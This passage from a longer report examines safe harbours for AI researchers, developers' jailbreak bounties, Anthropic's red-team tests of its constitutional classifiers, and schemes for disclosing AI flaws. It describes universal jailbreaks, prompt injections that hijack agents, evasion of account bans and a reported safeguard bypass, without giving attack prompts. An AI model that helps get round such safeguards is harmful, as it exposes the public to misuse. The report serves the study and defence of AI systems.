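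The proposal's criteria could still exclude people who do useful work outside institutions. An artist such as Southen might fail the check for a recognised research affiliation, even though his suspension was the proposal's main example. He would then need an approved organisation to sponsor him. The same applies to a pharmacist who notices an AI assistant recommending a dangerous dose.

Voluntary promises also depend on companies being willing to make them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to Congress in June 2024 that it already encouraged companies to offer bounties and legal protection for security research, but had not done the same for research on AI safety.

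### HackerOne's version for AI research

HackerOne launched a standard promise for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It had previously asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's policy on good-faith research applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

The table compares the definition in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with the one in the company's Gold Standard safe harbour for security research.

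| | Security research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Accessing a computer | Accessing or using an AI system |
| Purpose | Solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability | To test, evaluate, investigate or correct a potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
| Method | Designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public | The same |
| Main use of the findings | Making that class of device or service, or its users, safer | Making the AI system, or its users, safer |

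The words "unintended outcome" make the biggest difference. If the travel company adopts the AI version, the researcher who gets smuggling advice from its assistant does not have to argue that the advice is a security flaw. The definition also leaves out "solely", which had worried some security researchers.

In other respects the AI definition may be too narrow. The findings must primarily serve the safety of the AI system or "those who use such AI system", but AI can also harm people who never use it. A company could argue that the definition excludes research like Southen's, which mainly helped artists whose pictures the model had copied. It could say the same about a study showing that its assistant steers customers towards expensive hotels, if the company intended it to. The researcher might reply that this is still a flaw, but the statement does not define "flaw".

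The company's promises largely match those in the Gold Standard, but it waives conflicting terms only "on a limited basis". If someone else sues the researcher, the company will vouch for her only if she asks and it has the information. HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may not qualify, including withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product.

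The promise applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher who runs 600 prompts and finds nothing wrong may see nothing to report, but sending the company a short summary would be a sensible precaution.

Like the Gold Standard, the statement does not cover third parties' systems. This could be a serious gap for AI, because many companies build their assistants on another developer's model. The travel company can authorise tests of its own instructions and filters, but it cannot waive the model supplier's claims. The supplier might also see the researcher's prompts as misuse by the travel company and restrict the company's account.

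HackerOne's statement also does not mention suspensions. A researcher could argue that a company cannot close her account for breaking a usage policy if it has exempted her from that policy. That might help her in a dispute, but it would not stop an automated system from closing the account. HackerOne has therefore adopted most of the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but not the technical one.

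Unlike the security version, the AI version does not apply to new programmes by default. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company that adopts it can withdraw only through HackerOne's staff, and adopting it does not expand the programme's scope. HackerOne named no adopters at launch. Its announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense as customers, but customers do not have to adopt the statement. Researchers can check a programme's page for a badge showing that it has adopted the statement.

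### What developers' own terms protect

OpenAI was the first developer to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought this came closer to full legal protection than anything the other six developers offered, but that it was still unclear which activities the safe harbour covered.

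By July 2024, OpenAI had worded the promise more broadly in the rules of its security bounty. It offered a safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy", but no payment for jailbreaks, which researchers had to report through a separate form. The rules also took precedence over any conflicting agreement, so a researcher could argue that they overrode the usage policy.

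The same rules told researchers to test only systems within the scope and described problems with a model's answers as "strictly out of scope". The better reading is that OpenAI would not pay for such findings but would still protect the research. Reading the rules as a ban on testing for jailbreaks would leave OpenAI's promise about model research covering very little. Researchers had to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI allowed them to publish. OpenAI aimed to decide within 90 days but did not guarantee it.

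In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It also excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, but it accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions. A researcher who opens another account after being suspended, as Southen did at Midjourney, may therefore be exploiting a weakness that OpenAI pays people to report.

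Anthropic's public terms still make the distinction that Longpre and colleagues criticised. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Its bounty policy, published on HackerOne in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented answers. In both documents, Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith, although it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the rules.

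Anthropic nevertheless invites people to email it reports of jailbreaks, with enough detail to reproduce them. Its safe harbour applies to those who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and it is doubtful whether that covers research on jailbreaks, which the policy excludes. Anthropic may not intend to sue anyone who accepts its invitation, but a cautious university lawyer would want a written assurance that it won't.

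| | OpenAI, July 2024 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for jailbreak research | Yes, if the researcher follows the policy | Doubtful under the public policy |
| Payment under the security bounty | No | No |
| Where to report a jailbreak | Separate form | Separate email address |
| Publishing a vulnerability | After OpenAI's permission, with a target of 90 days | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

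In 2024, Meta's safe harbour for its Llama 2 model covered privacy and security problems, such as extracting the model's training data, but not harmful answers in general. Google had a bounty but no safe harbour for research on its models' behaviour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

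Meta let people download Llama 2, so researchers could test it on their own computers without the risk that Meta would cut them off for breaking its usage policy. Longpre and colleagues name this as one reason why so many chose Llama. But researchers generally prefer to test the systems that millions of people already use, and they still need an account for most of those.

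## Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay outsiders who find flaws in their AI products, but only Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks. Their rewards are mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across most or all of a set of forbidden requests. Both companies now concentrate on questions about biological threats. Google asks people to report harmful answers through channels outside its bounty.

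### What each company pays for

Anthropic had been running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024 it began offering money for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* gives the top reward as $15,000 and lists subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company raised the top reward to $25,000 for a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

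When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants into a continuing programme. By May 2026, it was offering up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to its biological questions. Participants apply through HackerOne and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not what the questions are, how the safeguards work or who else takes part.

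OpenAI originally excluded model safety problems from its bug bounty because, it said in 2023, they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It made an exception in July 2025 with a bounty for universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user (OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

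That September OpenAI followed with a bounty for GPT-5, offering $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). The round for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 had five questions and covered the model only in the Codex desktop app (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026)). In July OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

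OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is public and covers different problems. For example, OpenAI pays when an attacker's text takes control of someone else's AI agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It may also pay for other flaws, except jailbreaks, if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Quinn reported on the technology site DIGIT that the top reward was $7,500.

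The much larger sums OpenAI announced in November 2026 are for security vulnerabilities. A critical flaw in a core product can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The $100,000 maximum dates from March 2025 (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). In November, OpenAI added the bonuses and, on average, more than quadrupled the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium to critical findings, but it did not change the reward for a jailbreak.

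Google began accepting some reports about generative AI in 2023. It sent possible copyright problems to a separate channel (Google, 2023). In October 2025 it launched a dedicated AI bounty that excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google still encourages people to report harmful content, but does not believe a reward programme is the right way to handle it. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the maximum reward as $30,000 rather than $20,000, probably because it includes bonuses.

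SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections among the exclusions. In these attacks, an attacker inserts instructions into material that a model reads. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends only content violations elsewhere. Google may exclude the technique itself but pay for some of its consequences, such as the theft of a user's data.

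| | Anthropic, jailbreaks | OpenAI, biology | OpenAI, safety | Google, AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account bans | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse |
| Eligibility | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Public | Public |
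| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement | No such agreement announced | Allows publication |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Main exclusions | Narrow jailbreaks, ordinary security flaws | Other subjects and older models | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, harmful content |

### The invited test of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks tested its "constitutional classifiers", AI models that check a user's request and the main model's answer and block either if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

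*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, these testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on testers' own reports.

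An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. A question counted as answered if the tester's answer earned at least half as many marks for detail as the unsafeguarded model's answers. Testers learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. The researchers thought the most successful reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

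Anthropic still paid out $95,000, because rewards rose with the number of questions answered. That total includes almost $3,000 for completing surveys and works out to about $20 per estimated hour.

The classifiers also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for this version to be usable as a product. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a count of jailbreaks means little without the refusal rate. Anthropic later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but tested it with automated attacks rather than with the same group of people.

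One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged the answer but an error elsewhere in the system had then let through a short stretch of text, so it did not count the report. This was reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Unlike the invited test, it had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The company offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

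According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak, and it considered a second entrant's jailbreak borderline. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak.

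Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had not won the advertised ones. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total.

Anthropic's count of 339 participants probably leaves out anyone who failed the first level, because its chart shows 339 people passing that level. The automated grader also made mistakes. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

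### Later rounds

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four later systems, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. In the paper, a jailbreak counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Ordinary requests refused |
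|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Quick check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Version designed for wide use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The system in the top row uses the same basic design as the system in the invited test but refuses far fewer ordinary requests. Testers found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every question in its test, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The invited test's result of zero therefore did not hold for a practical version of the design.

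The newest system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the newest system were no stronger than the one in the top row, and the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two had fallen at random among their queries, the newest system would have had one or none about 15 per cent of the time. Comparing all three newer systems with the one in the top row gives stronger evidence of improvement, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. However, both calculations treat each query as an independent attempt, although a tester may send hundreds of variations on one idea. The rounds also differed in their questions and rewards.

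According to a footnote in the same paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. None of the bounty's participants had found one, which is a better reason to be cautious about relying on bounties.

### What a successful break shows

A successful break proves that a weakness exists, even if many other attempts fail. It does not show how often the weakness will lead to harm, which also depends on how many people would find the jailbreak, how many of them want to hurt someone, whether the answers are correct, and whether the attacker can carry out the rest of the plan. The demonstration's single universal jailbreak in over 300,000 chats is not a rate of harm, because everyone there was trying to break the system and someone with one working jailbreak can use it repeatedly.

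Sharma and colleagues tried to relate their results to real danger with a simple model of a multi-step project. Based on their best tester, they assumed that an attacker would have a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step project would be about 0.6 per cent. But the model treats the steps as independent, and a jailbreak that works for one question may well work for the next. An attacker can also try again. The researchers present the model only as an illustration.

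How a jailbreak is interpreted can matter a great deal, as the US government's reaction to a narrow one in June 2026 shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Over 1,000 hours of bounty testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

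Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison was the right one, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker could get the same help from a widely available model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests.

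Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. Anthropic's example is one that makes a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, but any scanner can now find the flaw. The company also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting such jailbreaks in Fable 5, though its announcement did not mention a reward.

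Some reported breaks turn out not to be breaks. Kovacs wrote in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had examined one researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. The company said the rest contained only general information that was already public.

### What a failure to break shows

When nobody breaks a system, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how often similar testers would succeed. Suppose each of n testers has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, and they work independently. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

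(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 183 testers, the limit is 3/183, or about 1.6 per cent. The result of the invited test is therefore compatible with as many as 164 successes among 10,000 similar testers, though the true number could be much lower, or even zero.

The limit would fall to 0.7 per cent if the calculation included all 405 people invited, but more than half of them did little or no testing. Counting the break that Anthropic blamed on an error elsewhere in the system would instead raise the limit to about 2.6 per cent.

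By the same reasoning, the results of the invited test and the public demonstration are consistent. If each of the 183 testers had the demonstration's success rate of one in 339, there would be about a 58 per cent chance that all of them failed. A company that ran only the invited test could easily have overestimated its system's strength.

No successes in 4,720 hours also implies a rate of at most about one success per 1,570 hours of similar work, if every hour is equally likely to produce a break. That assumption is doubtful because testers learn as they go and may need many hours before they have any real chance.

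### How attackers differ from testers

These limits apply only to people like the testers, working under the same conditions. Many real attackers would have less skill and give up sooner, but a well-funded team could have more expertise, more time and better tools, like the experts who broke the two-stage system outside the bounty.

If one attacker posts a jailbreak online, thousands of others can use it without any skill. More than 164 in 10,000 people could therefore end up using a jailbreak, because that figure limits only how many would find one themselves.

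In other ways, the testers had an easier task than real attackers. Anthropic described the system to the invited testers and told them which answers had passed. In the demonstration, an automated grader gave participants immediate feedback, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update its defences.

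Someone who finds a jailbreak may not report it if they think the reward is too low or don't want to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so an absence of reports does not prove that nobody succeeded. If a bounty pays only the first winner, as in the GPT-5 round, everyone else has less reason to continue once they hear that someone has won. Anthropic's invited testers could earn the full reward with answers only half as detailed as an unprotected model's, which gave them little reason to seek more detailed ones. In later rounds, the company added 5 per cent to the reward for each especially detailed answer.

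The length of a test can also affect its result. If Anthropic had ended its demonstration after five days, it would have reported that hundreds of people had tried and none had passed all eight levels. The first successes came three days after it announced the prizes, so it is unclear whether they resulted from the extra time or the money.

A bounty's scope also limits what its results show. A failure to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in a desktop coding app is weak evidence that the same model would resist jailbreaks in another product, where the safeguards may differ. Success or failure on five biology questions does not show how well a model handles questions about explosives.

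### Catastrophic misuse and everyday harms

These programmes pay the most to prevent a few catastrophic kinds of misuse. A pharmacist who notices an AI assistant recommending a dangerous dose cannot claim $35,000 from Anthropic or $50,000 from OpenAI, and neither can someone who shows that an assistant gives worse help to customers with foreign names. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty might accept either report if the problem had a specific fix, but it does not list wrong advice or discrimination among the problems it seeks. Google would probably treat both as content problems. The findings that won prizes in Twitter's bias contest would not clearly qualify for any of these bounties.

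The companies' best argument for their priorities is how severe the harm could be. Sharma and colleagues explain that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to produce a dangerous weapon, and that a universal jailbreak could provide those answers. Even a small chance of mass deaths could justify spending more on finding such jailbreaks than on finding a common but minor fault.

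Such jailbreaks are also easier to judge. A company can write ten questions in advance, compare the answers with those of an unprotected model, and pay according to the score. The grading is imperfect, but participants know roughly what counts as success. Twitter's judges had no comparable standard for deciding whether one unfair crop was worse than another.

OpenAI once objected that safety problems are not discrete bugs with direct fixes. That objection is less convincing now, because companies find reports of universal jailbreaks worth paying for, and those aren't discrete bugs either. Anthropic's repair for Fable 5, for example, involved training a classifier, but it missed a small fraction of attempts and blocked more harmless requests. Difficulty of repair therefore cannot be the whole reason bounties leave out everyday harms.

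Those harms can add up. If an assistant answered 10 million questions about medicines a week and gave a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 answers, it would give 100 dangerous answers a week. A report of one of them would not reveal the rate. By the rule of three, pharmacists checking a random sample would need to read about 300,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one dangerous dose. A bounty could encourage them to look where they expect mistakes, such as in children's doses or unusual combinations of drugs. Once they had found a pattern, the company could measure how often it occurred.

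A company running such a bounty would need a clear standard for a valid report. OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time would be too strict for medical advice, because giving a dangerous dose in one answer out of a hundred is still a serious problem. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON event used a more suitable test and paid people who showed that a model's documentation needed to change. A developer could similarly publish what its assistant should do when someone asks about a dose, and pay for evidence that it regularly does something else.

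Contests run by outside companies already cover some harms to ordinary users. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a recurring contest in which participants try to make AI agents leak private data, destroy files or make unintended payments. It built the contest with British and American government bodies and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October 2026 it relaunched its testing platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). These harms require an attacker, unlike the problem the pharmacist discovered, which she would have to report without expecting to be paid.

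## Reporting and publishing flaws in AI behaviour

A pharmacist who notices an AI assistant recommending a dangerous dose has to work out whom to tell. A pharmacy chain may have built the assistant on another company's model, and models from two or three other developers may make the same mistake. None of these companies is likely to have a quick fix, because the mistake comes from the model's training rather than from a single line of code.

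Software security has a routine called coordinated disclosure for flaws that affect many products. MITRE, an American nonprofit, manages a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number so that people who use the software can check whether they need the fix. Nothing as well established exists for harmful AI behaviour.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes adapting this routine to machine learning under the name coordinated flaw disclosure. It would keep the private report, the time to respond and the public catalogue, and have someone settle disputes, as MITRE does in software. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own open-source projects, and a researcher who disagrees with its decision can appeal to MITRE.

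The main change is in what people can report. CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, whereas Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer would set out that intent and scope in a model card, a standard document describing what a model is for.

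This definition covers bias and bad advice, but its reach depends on how much the developer writes down. If the travel company's model card promised only that its assistant "helps customers", a researcher would struggle to prove that giving worse help to people with foreign names was outside the assistant's scope. She would have a better argument under the wider definition of a flaw, which includes breaches of an implicit policy.

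Cattell and colleagues also ask for statistical evidence, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A spam filter's developer learns almost nothing from one spam email that gets through, but an easy method for getting spam through is worth reporting. They acknowledge that a few kinds of mistake are unacceptable even once.

In the smuggling example, a short story drew the advice out of the assistant in four attempts out of fifty. Suppose the model card claims that such tricks work 1 per cent of the time. If that were true, four or more successes in fifty would happen in only about one test in 630, so the report looks like strong evidence against the claim. If two of the four answers are too vague to count, the evidence is much weaker, because two or more successes would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The researcher may also have tried 20 stories and reported only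 the best one. Even if the company's claim is true, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 would succeed at least four times, so a fair report has to include the stories that failed.

Cattell and colleagues expect disputes over whether reported flaws are real. Someone can collect a few damning answers from a model that works as intended, and a company can reject a sound report by citing error rates that outsiders cannot check. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, for example, outsiders could not tell whether the newspaper had found a general tendency to copy its articles or had selected unusual cases.

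The 2024 DEF CON event tried this approach on the OLMo model, with detailed model cards and an independent panel to settle disputes. A permanent panel for commercial models would be harder to run because a company might ignore a ruling it disliked, whereas OLMo's makers had agreed to take part.

Users often cannot see which version of an online model they are using, and once the developer changes it, outsiders cannot repeat the original test. Researchers should therefore save the prompts, answers and dates before reporting a flaw.

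### FLARE-AI's single form

Someone who finds a flaw in several developers' models may have to report it to each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form released in 2026, so that people can report a flaw to several developers in one submission. They first surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

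Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports, which could deter researchers who fear losing their accounts. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that some of the forms existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but longer forms were not always more useful. Developers wanted to know which version of a model the reporter had used, in which country they had used it, and whether they had reached it through the developer's own website or another company's product. Most forms had a dedicated field only for the model's name. Only two had a question about whether the flaw was already public.

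A researcher who reported one flaw to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through their security forms would have to fill in at least 17 fields. FLARE-AI requires six, with up to 30 in total for people who want to give more detail.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- whether the flaw has already caused harm
- whether someone with bad intentions could use it
- whether it involves child sexual abuse material

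Suppose the researcher reports the smuggling story. As far as she knows, nobody has acted on the advice, so she answers no to the first question. She answers yes to the second because a smuggler could use it, and no to the third. The form then classifies her submission as a vulnerability report and adds questions about attackers. She names the model behind the assistant, describes the story and its success rate, and states when she plans to publish. The form also shows her the developer's usage policies so she can identify the rule the answer breaks.

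FLARE-AI then suggests where to send the report. Naming the model adds its developer to the list. If the story also works on two other developers' models, she can add those developers too. For a security problem, the form can suggest the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies deal with flaws that affect several products. She chooses the final recipients, or downloads the report and sends it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. The list is mainly AI developers, security agencies and databases, so she would probably have to write to the travel company separately.

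If the pharmacist reports a dangerous dose that nobody has taken, it is a hazard, because it could cause harm without an attacker. If a patient has taken it and become ill, it is an incident, and the form would suggest sending the report to databases that record such harm. If a reporter answers yes to the question about child abuse material, the form blocks the submission and directs them to specialist authorities, since even holding the evidence may be a crime.

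The question about whether real-world harm has occurred is hard to answer. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, the answer is yes, although the report describes someone extracting part of OpenAI's models during testing. Organisations that coordinate security reports had warned during the consultation that the term "real-world" was confusing. If reporters interpret the question differently, a database could count successful tests alongside injuries.

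Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps companies handle them faster. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. These trials exposed confusing wording but could not show whether the researchers would report more in future. Less paperwork should encourage people to report, but it also lets someone send a false report to a dozen companies at once, and each would have to check it. An unfixed jailbreak is also more likely to leak if more organisations have a copy.

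The form's main advantage is that it does not rely on competing AI developers to warn each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could have the same weakness.

### When to warn the developer first

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tests AI models, does not give developers advance notice of every flaw. The current version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.

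To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely regarded as undesirable. It must also give attackers meaningful help and have a specific fix that the developer can feasibly make. Transluce counts ordinary security flaws and a small number of severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks, as vulnerabilities. It classes most other problems with a model's conduct as behavioural flaws, including excessive flattery, deception, hate speech and harmful responses to people with mental health problems.

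Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is already public, Transluce normally publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could be affected.

Transluce decides case by case whether to keep a behavioural flaw private. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would protect the public or leave people using an unsafe product.

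Giving the developer advance notice works best when publishing a flaw would help attackers and a fix is on its way. Both conditions may be missing when an assistant recommends dangerous doses of medicine. If it gave 100 such answers a week, it would give about 860 more during a 60-day wait. An earlier warning would not help attackers and could persuade patients to check their doses. A short delay might still be worthwhile if the developer could add a reliable check within a few days, and Transluce's case-by-case approach allows for that.

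Some flaws do not fit clearly into either category. A universal jailbreak may have no complete fix, but Transluce still treats it as a security vulnerability because of the damage it could do. Transluce would probably class the smuggling story as a behavioural flaw because it works only occasionally and on one subject, whereas FLARE-AI would call it a vulnerability. A developer that receives reports through both routes cannot assume that "vulnerability" means the same thing in each.

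Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help criminals, such as instructions for making weapons. It may also keep some of its test prompts private, because a developer who saw them all could block those exact prompts and appear to have solved the wider problem. It may give no advance notice to companies that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to protect researchers.

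### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet a requirement of AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent AI evaluations. Evaluators who follow the standard must publish and implement a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

AEF-1 also covers evaluators' independence from the companies whose models they test. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It discloses which versions of a model it could test, refuses funding that depends on the results, and controls its own analysis. It shows developers a report before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they cannot have a result removed for making them look bad. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

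These conditions are useful because readers of a published report may otherwise be unable to tell that the evaluator had too little access or had to leave something out. But AEF-1 cannot give an evaluator access to a model. A developer that dislikes the conditions can refuse to cooperate, and the evaluator must then either accept worse terms or test only what the public can use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

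In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some is commercially sensitive and some could help attackers. METR can examine that evidence and publish its conclusions.

The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

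METR had previously worked under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, but METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR also saw extensive other data that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning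 threshold.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement in detail. The table compares these terms with those of METR's November review and with the position of a researcher whose only contract is the developer's ordinary terms.

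| | Researcher with an ordinary account | METR's November review of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Released products | Private risk report and extensive internal data | A few models, including at least one unreleased, with their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Researcher decides | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
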